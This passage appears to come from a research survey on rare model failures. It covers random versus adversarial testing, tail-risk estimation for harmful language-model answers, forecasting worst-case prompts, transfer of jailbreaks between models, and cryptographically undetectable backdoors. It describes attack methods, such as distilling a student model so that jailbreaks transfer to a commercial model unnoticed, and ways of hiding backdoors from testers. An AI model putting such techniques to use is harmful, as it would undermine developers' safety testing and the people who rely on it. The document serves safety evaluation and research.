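| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Clothing | 53% | 0.1% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | 77% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97% | – | – | 1.4% |

The noise columns give the share of attackable images on which at least one of the 2,000 random changes caused an error. These figures are low, but a tester who tried only one random change per image would find far fewer errors.

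Sutton and colleagues explain the contrast by the number of dimensions. Since only about 1/√n of the noise's length points towards the decision boundary, noise of length δ crosses a flat boundary at a distance ε with a probability of roughly

1 − Φ(√n × ε/δ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This chance shrinks exponentially as n grows. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and noise ten times as long as the attack, it is about one in 70 million.

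At that rate, 2,000 random changes would almost never find an error, but in the experiment they found one for 41 per cent of the images. The difference may arise because the real boundaries are curved or because the attack missed shorter steps. If the shortest steps were about 60 per cent as long as those the attack found, the formula would give roughly the observed share. Either way, the ImageNet figures are much lower than those for small images, as the theory predicts for inputs with more dimensions.

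The theory also requires a gap between the images and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which typical inputs get closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, and random noise keeps a fixed chance of causing an error. Such a classifier would be useless, because any small disturbance could change its answer. A good classifier keeps its inputs at some distance from the boundary, which is also why random tests rarely reveal its weakness. Adding noise to the CIFAR-10 training images lowered accuracy considerably and left the networks about as easy to attack.

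### Prompts that almost never fail

A language model samples its answers, so it can fail only rarely even when given the same prompt repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

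Failure probabilities vary enormously between prompts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)? (2025)* attributes the steady rise in successful attacks with repeated attempts to a long tail of prompts that very rarely succeed on any one attempt. Even prompts with the same meaning can have very different probabilities. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million in the original wording and 19 per cent in the worst rewording. The worst of 25 rewordings overstates the effect of a typical one, but a tester who tried only the original wording would have had almost no chance of seeing a failure.

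To measure such small probabilities, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then sampled answers from the altered model. To correct for the change, they weighted each harmful answer x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered one. The average weight over all sampled answers, counting harmless ones as 0, estimates the original model's failure probability. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

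### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer may be able to test a thousand prompts before release, while users will send billions. Jones and colleagues proposed a way to predict the highest failure probability among the many from the results on the few. They convert each prompt's probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores and note what share S of the prompts lies above each one. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

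ln S = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten points and extend the line. The highest score they expect among n prompts is the one at which S = 1/n, so ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

For example, if −ln p is 20 for the prompt at the top 1 per cent of a test and 10 for the prompt at the top 0.1 per cent, then −ln p on the straight line halves with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | −ln p of the worst prompt | Its failure probability |
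|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.0000002% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failures, but could still predict that one prompt in 100,000 would produce a failure about 8 per cent of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous substances, using between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. They measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to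 all the scores.

A smaller experiment sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. All these tests drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source, and the large set was at most a thousand times the size of the small one.

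### When the worst prompts are of a different kind

The straight-line forecast relies on the worst prompts following the same trend as ordinary ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested such forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, by measuring the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

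A rare kind of prompt can cause errors that random testing misses. In one experiment, users try to extract a password that the model was told to keep secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87 per cent chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts almost always contains at least one. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores come from ordinary attacks and carry no information about the optimised ones. Fitting a different curve or using more careful statistics would not help.

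Clustering makes failures easier to repair but harder to forecast. If the worst failures form one group, a developer who finds it may be able to repair them all at once, but a forecast based on prompts outside the group will miss them. If failures instead become gradually more likely across all kinds of prompts, the forecast can work, but there is no single group to repair.

Angell and colleagues obtained accurate forecasts with their own probability estimates, but on an easier test. They randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a set that stood for deployment. Most requests would have had rewordings in both sets, so the deployment set was unlikely to contain an entirely new kind of prompt.

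Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. For a small model, this reduced the forecast's squared error on held-out toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They tested the method only on new prompts of the kinds used in training.

A company with many real conversations can also measure failures directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) took conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. It used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave in 20 specified ways after release. Across three releases, the predictions were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than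 assuming that the rates would stay the same, but they did better where rates changed substantially. The worst prediction, of how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times too low, apparently because the simulation did not match the real system closely enough.

Like any random test, the approach can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but this works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky.

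### Failures that no efficient tester can find

Someone who trains a model for a client could also plant failures in it on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied how well such a person could hide them. Their backdoors come with a secret key, and anyone who has it can slightly change any input to make the classifier give whatever answer they choose.

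Their main theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. If they do, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no efficient tester who submits inputs and sees the outputs can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

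The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. Valid signatures are so rare among all possible strings that there is practically no chance of guessing one. The planted failures are equally rare, even though there is one close to every input. On the spheres, a search guided by the network's loss found errors that 20 million random tests had missed. No efficient search can find the planted failures, even if the tester can read the classifier's code. Reading the code might reveal that there is a backdoor, but not which inputs trigger it.

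For a narrower class of models, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it covers only networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, which excludes ordinary pre-trained models. Other researchers have since used stronger cryptographic tools to extend the guarantee to more general networks and language models, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes those constructions as far from practical. For most large models, then, a tester with access to the weights may still be able to detect a backdoor, but one who can only send queries cannot if the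 trainer used the signature method.

A client can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the classifier's answers. It works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and a trainer who knows how much noise the client will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Further training by the client may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a trainer can build a network whose weights don't change under ordinary training steps.

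A tester could also learn more from one planted failure in the single-layer networks than in the construction that uses signatures. In the single-layer networks, the same small change triggers the backdoor on every input, much like a universal perturbation. No efficient method will find that change from the weights alone, but a tester could work it out by comparing one altered input with its original, and then reproduce every other planted failure. With signatures, even a large collection of triggering inputs does not help anyone produce a new one.

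## Why an attack on one model works on another

Failures that arise in ordinary training often affect other models too, even those built by different companies, whereas a planted backdoor affects only the model that contains it. This transfer is evidence about what causes the failures. Suppose that two models each fail on 1 per cent of a set of prompts. If the failures were independent, the second model would fail on only 1 per cent of the prompts that the first fails on. A much higher share would suggest a common cause, which could be in the models or in the prompts, since some prompts may be hard for any model.

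### Shared mistakes on ordinary questions

Multiple-choice tests offer a simple way to measure shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 language models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, where every question has three wrong options, the models agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. On the larger one, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 13 per cent.

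Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this similarity. If the key is wrong, accurate models that give the right answer will be scored as making the same mistake.

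Newer models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models' errors were independent, multiplying their individual accuracies would give the expected results.

| Result | Questions expected | Questions observed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 models right | about 3 | 95 |
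| Some right, some wrong | about 302 | 205 |
| All 15 models wrong | practically none | 5 |

When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was therefore less accurate (84.3 per cent) than the best single model (90.5 per cent). Of the five questions that every model missed, two had "both" or "none" as the correct answer, one depended on a document the models had not seen, and Manrique and colleagues judged the other two ambiguous or legally contested.

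Nearly all models seem to fail on a few of the same questions, but most errors are less widely shared. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 leading models tested gave wrong answers to the same 3 per cent or so of questions, far more than the average correlation between pairs of models would predict. How often models share errors also depends on how capable they are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, but only 0.07 between leading and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

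Shared errors limit what a tester gains by asking more models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models on estimation questions had a correlation of 0.59. The value of n answers with correlation ρ, expressed as a number of independent answers, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.59, 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

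Models can share mistakes without those mistakes forming groups. If a missing piece of knowledge caused many errors, each model would tend to get the questions that needed it all right or all wrong. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such groups in 24 models' answers to 500 questions, after allowing for the models' overall skill. The largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. One small model chose "A" in 81 per cent of its replies, so it appeared to be good at questions whose correct answer was A. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters and not the questions.

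Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all four arrangements of the options. The remaining pattern was barely significant and depended on a few models, mainly two pairs of near-duplicates. The test could have missed real groups, because in simulations it detected a second skill only about a fifth of the time when that skill was half as strong as the first. The evidence that models share errors on ordinary questions is still much better than the evidence that those errors form groups.

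### Jailbreak strength and model similarity

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) asked when a jailbreak that works on one language model will work on another. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies, such as role-play and encoded text, to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times. Another language model scored every answer from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (a fully helpful and harmful reply).

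They summarised the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ in two ways:

strength = (s₁ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of s₁, …, s₁₀

A prompt that fails nine times and works perfectly once has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Most prompts got the same score every time, but nearly one in five scored 0 on some answers and 1 on others. Testing each prompt once can therefore hide transfer. If a prompt works in one answer out of ten on each of two models, a tester who samples one answer from each will see it work on both only 1 per cent of the time.

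To compare two models, Angell and colleagues checked whether they place the same prompts close together. They recorded each model's representation of 10,000 harmless prompts at a layer four-fifths of the way through the network. Then they linked each prompt to the 100 prompts with the nearest representations. The similarity of two models is the number of links found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. Here is a small example with four prompts and one link each:

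| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Love poem | Song lyrics | Song lyrics |
| Song lyrics | Love poem | Cake recipe |

The models have five distinct links in total and share three of them, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so if one model's representations were a rotated copy of the other's, the similarity would be 1.

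For every pair of models, Angell and colleagues tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether its success on the other would reach 0.5. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a prompt that worked on the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that failed on the second, and averaged the results for the two directions. The AUC was never low for pairs with high similarity, but it varied widely among pairs with low similarity, some of which also had a high AUC. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the AUC rose more steadily with similarity.

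The AUC measures whether two models are vulnerable to the same prompts, not how many prompts work on both. If only five jailbreaks worked on one model, and those five were the strongest on another, the AUC would be perfect. The comparison also can't show that similarity causes transfer, because similar models often come from the same family and may have had similar safety training.

### Making two models more alike

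To test causation, Angell and colleagues made one model more like another through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher". The student trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and, to preserve its safety training, on 5,120 of its own refusals. The teacher never received a harmful request during this process.

They did this with three pairs of models from different families. When a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters imitated a Gemma model with 27 billion, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. This means the two models shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest prompts before the imitation and about 59 after it. The similarity of the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

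In all three student-teacher pairs, prompts that worked well on the student became more successful on the teacher as the student's training went on. New attacks optimised on the student also transferred better after distillation than before. Attackers could use this method against a commercial model without sending it any suspicious requests before the final attack.

These experiments are better evidence of a causal link than the comparison of existing models, but besides making the models more similar, distillation also changes which prompts are strong on the student. If the extra refusals made the student harder to attack, only the most powerful jailbreaks would still count as strong, and these might work better on any model. Training the same student on a different model's answers would help test this. Transfer also didn't rise in step with similarity, which increased sharply at the start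 of training and then levelled off. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

An attacker with access to a model's weights can change its internal representations directly instead of changing the input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on inputs can transfer between models, but attacks on representations usually do not.

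Two networks can give the same output for every input but store their numbers in different orders. For example, one network stores a and then b, the other stores b and then a, and both output a. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds 5 to the first stored number in each network, only the first network's output changes, by 5.

The mathematical version replaces this swap with a random rotation Q of a representation with H dimensions. The first network's output is w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. If the attacker adds δ to the representation, the first network's output changes by w·δ and the second network's by w·(Qδ). The most effective δ of a given length points along w. Its effect on the second network, as a share of its effect on the first, is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw, and the average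 size of this share is about

√(2/(πH))

If the two models were sensitive to unrelated directions, an attack built on one would have little effect on the other. With 4,096 dimensions, the size of one Llama model's representations, the effect would typically be about 1.2 per cent of its original size, and half the time it would be in the wrong direction. The chance of it reaching even a tenth of the original size would be less than 3 in a billion. Random noise rarely points towards a decision boundary in a space with many dimensions for the same reason.

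Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments on ten image classifiers of the same design, trained from different random starting points. A fixed change to the pixels fooled the other classifiers about as often as the one they attacked, or slightly less often. Fixed changes to an inner layer worked on the attacked classifier but much less often on the others. Computing these changes from up to seven classifiers at once did not help.

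The experiment on language models used 80 "soft prompts", which are optimised lists of numbers that enter the network in place of words. These could jailbreak the model they were made for but rarely affected independently developed models. They transferred well among 13 versions of one Llama model, each given slightly different further training. The representations of the same text in those versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. The optimisation gave very different results from run to run, which makes the failures to transfer harder to interpret.

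Gupta and colleagues tried to explain why two earlier teams could not transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models. In many of these models, an adapter converts the image into numbers that the language model can process. Each model learns its own conversion, so a change to the image may act like an attack on the representation. Text jailbreaks did transfer between the 16 models Gupta and colleagues tested, although success on new models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The rule does not cover every attack on images, since universal perturbations computed from CLIP models also reduced the accuracy of complete vision-language models.

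The results of Angell and colleagues are consistent with this, because they used text jailbreaks and a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Two models can therefore group prompts in the same way, and share text jailbreaks, even if their internal numbers differ. A developer who blocks a harmful direction inside one model cannot directly copy that direction into an unrelated model, but can test both models with the same prompts.

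### When features share dimensions

One possible common cause is the way networks store information. Researchers often treat a representation as a sum of features, such as "contains fur" or "is in French", each with its own direction. A space with m dimensions has only m mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can store more than m features by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works well as long as few features are active at once.

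The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all other features i

Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1, to the reading of feature j, as much as switching feature j fully on. Natural inputs rarely activate so many features in the right combination, but an attacker can construct an input that does.

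Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea on an artificial task. Each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Because the correct answer is always known, the study can count only attacks that change the network's answer without changing the correct one.

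For this network, the most effective change to an input of class j that should be mistaken for class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, Wᵀ is its transpose, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. A standard attack found changes whose cosine with this prediction was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. That agreement is not surprising. The network is linear, so the formula gives the direction in which the margin between the two classes rises fastest, and the attack searches for just such directions. It is more telling that, when the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

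Stevinson and colleagues then trained networks from different random starting points and tested attacks made for one network on another. They varied how evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data.

| Training data | Arrangement of features | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each class occurs independently | Different in each network | 5% |
| Classes occur in pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
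| Each class tends to occur with its neighbours in a circle | Nearly the same | 98% |

Networks arrange features that often occur together to reduce interference between them. The more structure the data have, the fewer good arrangements there are, and the more likely two networks are to learn the same one. Stevinson and colleagues also proved that rotating the whole arrangement leaves the best attack on the input unchanged, a result that agrees with Gupta and colleagues' argument.

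The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. An attack that changes a classifier's answer from truck to car also shifts the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was restricted to representing its ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted these shifts well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 59 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the ten-dimensional one. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but that other causes may exist.

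In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) looked at whether robust networks have less superposition. In small artificial networks, where they could measure superposition exactly, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. Networks without this training had about twice as much interference.

In a real network, nobody knows the full list of features, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a representation from a small number of active features, on several versions of an ImageNet classifier. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its representations, which suggests less superposition. However, a robust classifier's representations could also be easier to rebuild because the classifier ignores fine detail. In another test, a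 strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts. A weaker, one-step attack barely changed the number.

### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same patterns from similar training data. Photographs of cats, for example, may contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help distinguish cats from dogs. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, so an attacker can add them to a photograph of a dog so that the network mistakes it for a cat.

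To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then labeled it with the network's wrong answer. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on unaltered ones. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

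| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% |
| Wrong, chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Wrong, with the same substitution for every photograph of a class | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy. With the random labels, a small part of the accuracy may come from visible features, because the alterations can affect these slightly too. The last row avoids this problem. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that relies on visible features will call normal dogs cats, so a network can score well only by using the faint patterns.

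Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on photographs from the last row. The original network's attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these photographs. In work they cite, Preetum Nakkiran constructed attacks that did not transfer, and a network trained on those did not learn to classify well. So some adversarial examples seem to be quirks of a single network.

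The two accounts are compatible. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, attacks succeed because of interference, even though the data contain no faint misleading patterns. In natural photographs, the experiment with wrong labels shows that many attacks carry real information about the new class. Whether a network can use a pattern safely may depend on how it stores that pattern. Both accounts also predict that making a network resist attacks will reduce its accuracy, because it must either give up useful patterns or store fewer features. The accuracy lost in adversarial training therefore cannot help decide between them.

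### Shared failures and clustered failures

Transfer alone does not show whether a model's failures are clustered or scattered. Two identical copies of a model share every failure, even if each failure is isolated from the others. Two different models might each have one large block of failures, but in different places, and so share none. High transfer between separately trained models shows only that many of their failures do not depend on the chance details of one training run.

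The proposed causes of transfer are better evidence about clustering than transfer itself. In the linear network of Stevinson and colleagues, the best attack from one class to another is the same for every input. With 90 classes there are 8,010 of these attacks, but they all lie in one 30-dimensional space because they act through the same narrow layer. The failures therefore share a few directions, even though the inputs can be far apart. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests the same for photographs. A new network learned to recognise normal cats from the alterations, which was possible only because the alterations towards "cat" had something in common across many images.

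The evidence on jailbreaks is less clear. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports results for 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Only 4.7 per cent of the prompts worked at least nine times out of ten on every model, and 6.7 per cent worked no more than one time in ten on any of them. The rest either varied between models or worked only some of the time. Reliable jailbreaks carried over more often between models built on the same base model, which is consistent with attacks transferring more often between similar models.

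A developer can therefore use jailbreaks from other models as an easy first test, especially if the models are closely related. But a model that resists them may still have failures of its own. The link between model similarity and shared jailbreaks also doesn't show that jailbreaks are clustered inside a model, because Angell and colleagues compared how models arrange harmless prompts and did not test whether jailbreaks lie close together.

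## Mapping where language models give harmful answers

A map of prompts could show whether jailbreaks lie close together. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) drew such maps for three language models. They concluded that harmful answers come from extended regions of prompts, which they call basins, rather than from isolated points. The maps support this conclusion less well than they seem to. If it is right, though, a developer could use the maps to find a model's weak regions and repair them one by one.

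### Drawing the map

Prompts have no natural position on a map, so Munshi and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-Mini, give each one two scores between 0 and 1. One score measures how indirect the prompt is, from a plain request to a metaphor or an invented scenario. The other measures how much authority the user claims, from none to that of an expert or administrator. Each score forms one axis of the map and is divided into 25 steps, which makes 625 cells.

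They filled the grid with a quality-diversity search, which looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps one prompt per cell. It began with 100 prompts about various harms. In each of 15,000 rounds, it picked a stored prompt and altered it, half the time by shifting it along one of the two axes. The model under test answered the new prompt, and the algorithm stored that prompt in the cell matching its scores if the cell was empty or held a prompt with a less harmful answer.

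Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each answer from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, such as fraud, malware and self-harm. Each prompt's score was the highest of the ten ratings, and a cell counted as failing if its score exceeded 0.5.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) had already used MAP-Elites on a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten styles of attack. After 2,000 rounds, about 92 of the 100 stored prompts drew harmful answers from the Llama models tested. The search did better when it could adapt prompts from other cells than when it improved each cell separately, which suggests that failures in different cells have something in common. But the distance between cells on that grid has no meaning, because the categories have no natural order. Fraud, for example, is no closer to violence than to self-harm. The scales that Munshi and colleagues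 chose at least put prompts with similar scores near each other.

### Three maps

| Model | Filled cells | Failing cells | Share of filled cells that fail | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 94% | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0.47 |

Llama-3-8B failed in almost every cell the search covered. GPT-OSS-20B failed mostly on direct requests that claimed little or moderate authority and on prompts that claimed the most authority. There were safe cells among the failing ones. GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.50.

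That ceiling is exactly the threshold for failure, and the scoring rule may have produced it. The published settings weight the judges' yes-or-no verdicts and their average probability equally. If the score is a simple average of the two, an answer that neither judge calls unsafe can't score more than 0.5. GPT-5-Mini's filled cells have a mean of 0.47 and a maximum of 0.50, so at least 70 per cent of them must have scored 0.4 or more. A slightly lower threshold would therefore have turned most of the map from safe to failing.

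### One bad prompt per cell

A cell counts as failing if at least one prompt in it produced a harmful answer. On Llama-3-8B, the search tried about 38 prompts for every cell it filled. If every prompt had the same 7 per cent chance of a harmful answer, wherever it lay on the map, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 38 tries would be 1 − 0.93³⁸, or about 94 per cent, which is the share of failing cells in the table. For GPT-OSS-20B, with about 66 tries per filled cell, a chance of 1.5 per cent per prompt would be enough to produce its share. The search did not spread its tries so evenly, and Llama-3-8B may fail far more often than 7 per cent of the time, but the map cannot show whether it does.

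The fact that failing cells touch is only weak evidence that failures are clustered. Failing cells cover 59 per cent of Llama-3-8B's grid, so even if they were placed at random, only about 3 in 100 would have no failing neighbour. On GPT-OSS-20B's map, which has fewer failing cells, about a third would have none. The concentration of GPT-OSS-20B's failures in two parts of the grid is therefore better evidence of real regions, unless the search tested those parts more heavily.

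The harmless rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested show how uneven such a small area can be. Most versions of a request would probably have landed in or near the same cell, yet their chances of a harmful answer could differ by several orders of magnitude. A search that keeps only the worst prompt would make such a cell look harmful throughout.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the same effect for attacks with adjustable settings. On Mistral-7B, the best of 36 versions of one attack succeeded on 81 per cent of 100 harmful requests, about five times the average for all versions. But for each request, at least one version worked, so a map with one cell per request would show a failure in every cell.

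### What two axes leave out

Neither axis represents the topic of a prompt. Because the score is the worst of ten categories, neighboring cells may hold a request for malware and a question about self-harm. A developer who retrained the model on one would have no particular reason to expect its answer to the other to improve.

The search can also put related prompts in neighbouring cells, because half of its changes shift an existing prompt along an axis. A row of failing cells may therefore contain the same successful request framed in different ways. That would be a real cluster, but a much narrower one than a region where many kinds of prompts draw harmful answers. Readers would need the stored prompts to tell the two apart, and Munshi and colleagues withheld them to avoid helping attackers.

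The maps also have cells with no prompt, 231 for Llama-3-8B and 398 for GPT-OSS-20B. When Munshi and colleagues tried a rival search method on GPT-OSS-20B, it filled 395 cells, of which only 73 failed. The share of this model's explored cells that fail is therefore 64 per cent with their own method and 18 per cent with the rival. (The comparison contains at least one error, because it credits another method with 173 failing cells on Llama-3-8B, although that method filled only 45.) The maps may also leave out some safe cells. The settings list a score of 0.05 as the threshold for an empty cell. If a cell counts as empty when its worst answer scores below that, the map omits the places where the model is safest.

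### Overlap between five further models

Munshi and colleagues ran shorter searches of 3,000 prompts on Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. The searches filled between 19 and 28 per cent of the grid on average. All five models had failing cells, with averages ranging from 71 for Haiku 3.5 to 146 for Mistral Large 3. For some models, the count varied widely between runs. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 128 failing cells over three runs, with a standard deviation of 84.

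All five models failed in the same 28 cells. If each model's failures had fallen on the grid independently, the expected number of such cells would be less than 0.1. For each pair of models, between 48% and 69% of the cells in at least one archive were in both.

Similar models do share jailbreaks, so some overlap is expected, but the search probably adds to it. Every run placed prompts the same way, and if that method favours certain cells, the models will appear to share them. The twelve highest-scoring shared cells lie in only five columns and five rows, and only two of them touch. A region of common weakness should form a patch of adjacent cells. This pattern looks more like the output of a language model that was asked for a number between 0 and 1 and kept giving the same few answers. The published counts also leave 136 of the 625 cells unaccounted for.

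### Can rewriting prompts remove the regions?

Munshi and colleagues argue that no continuous method of rewriting risky prompts before they reach the model can remove these regions. They rely on a theorem that *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves for a defence D that turns each prompt x into another prompt D(x).

The theorem assumes that the space of prompts is in one piece and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. It also assumes that the harm score f and the defence are continuous, so neither jumps as the prompt changes gradually, and that the defence leaves every safe prompt unchanged. Safe prompts with scores such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 can then approach a prompt that scores exactly 0.5. The defence leaves the safe prompts unchanged, and because it cannot jump, it must leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged too. So at least one prompt at the threshold always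 gets through. Bhatt and colleagues note that this is harmless if an answer at the threshold is harmless.

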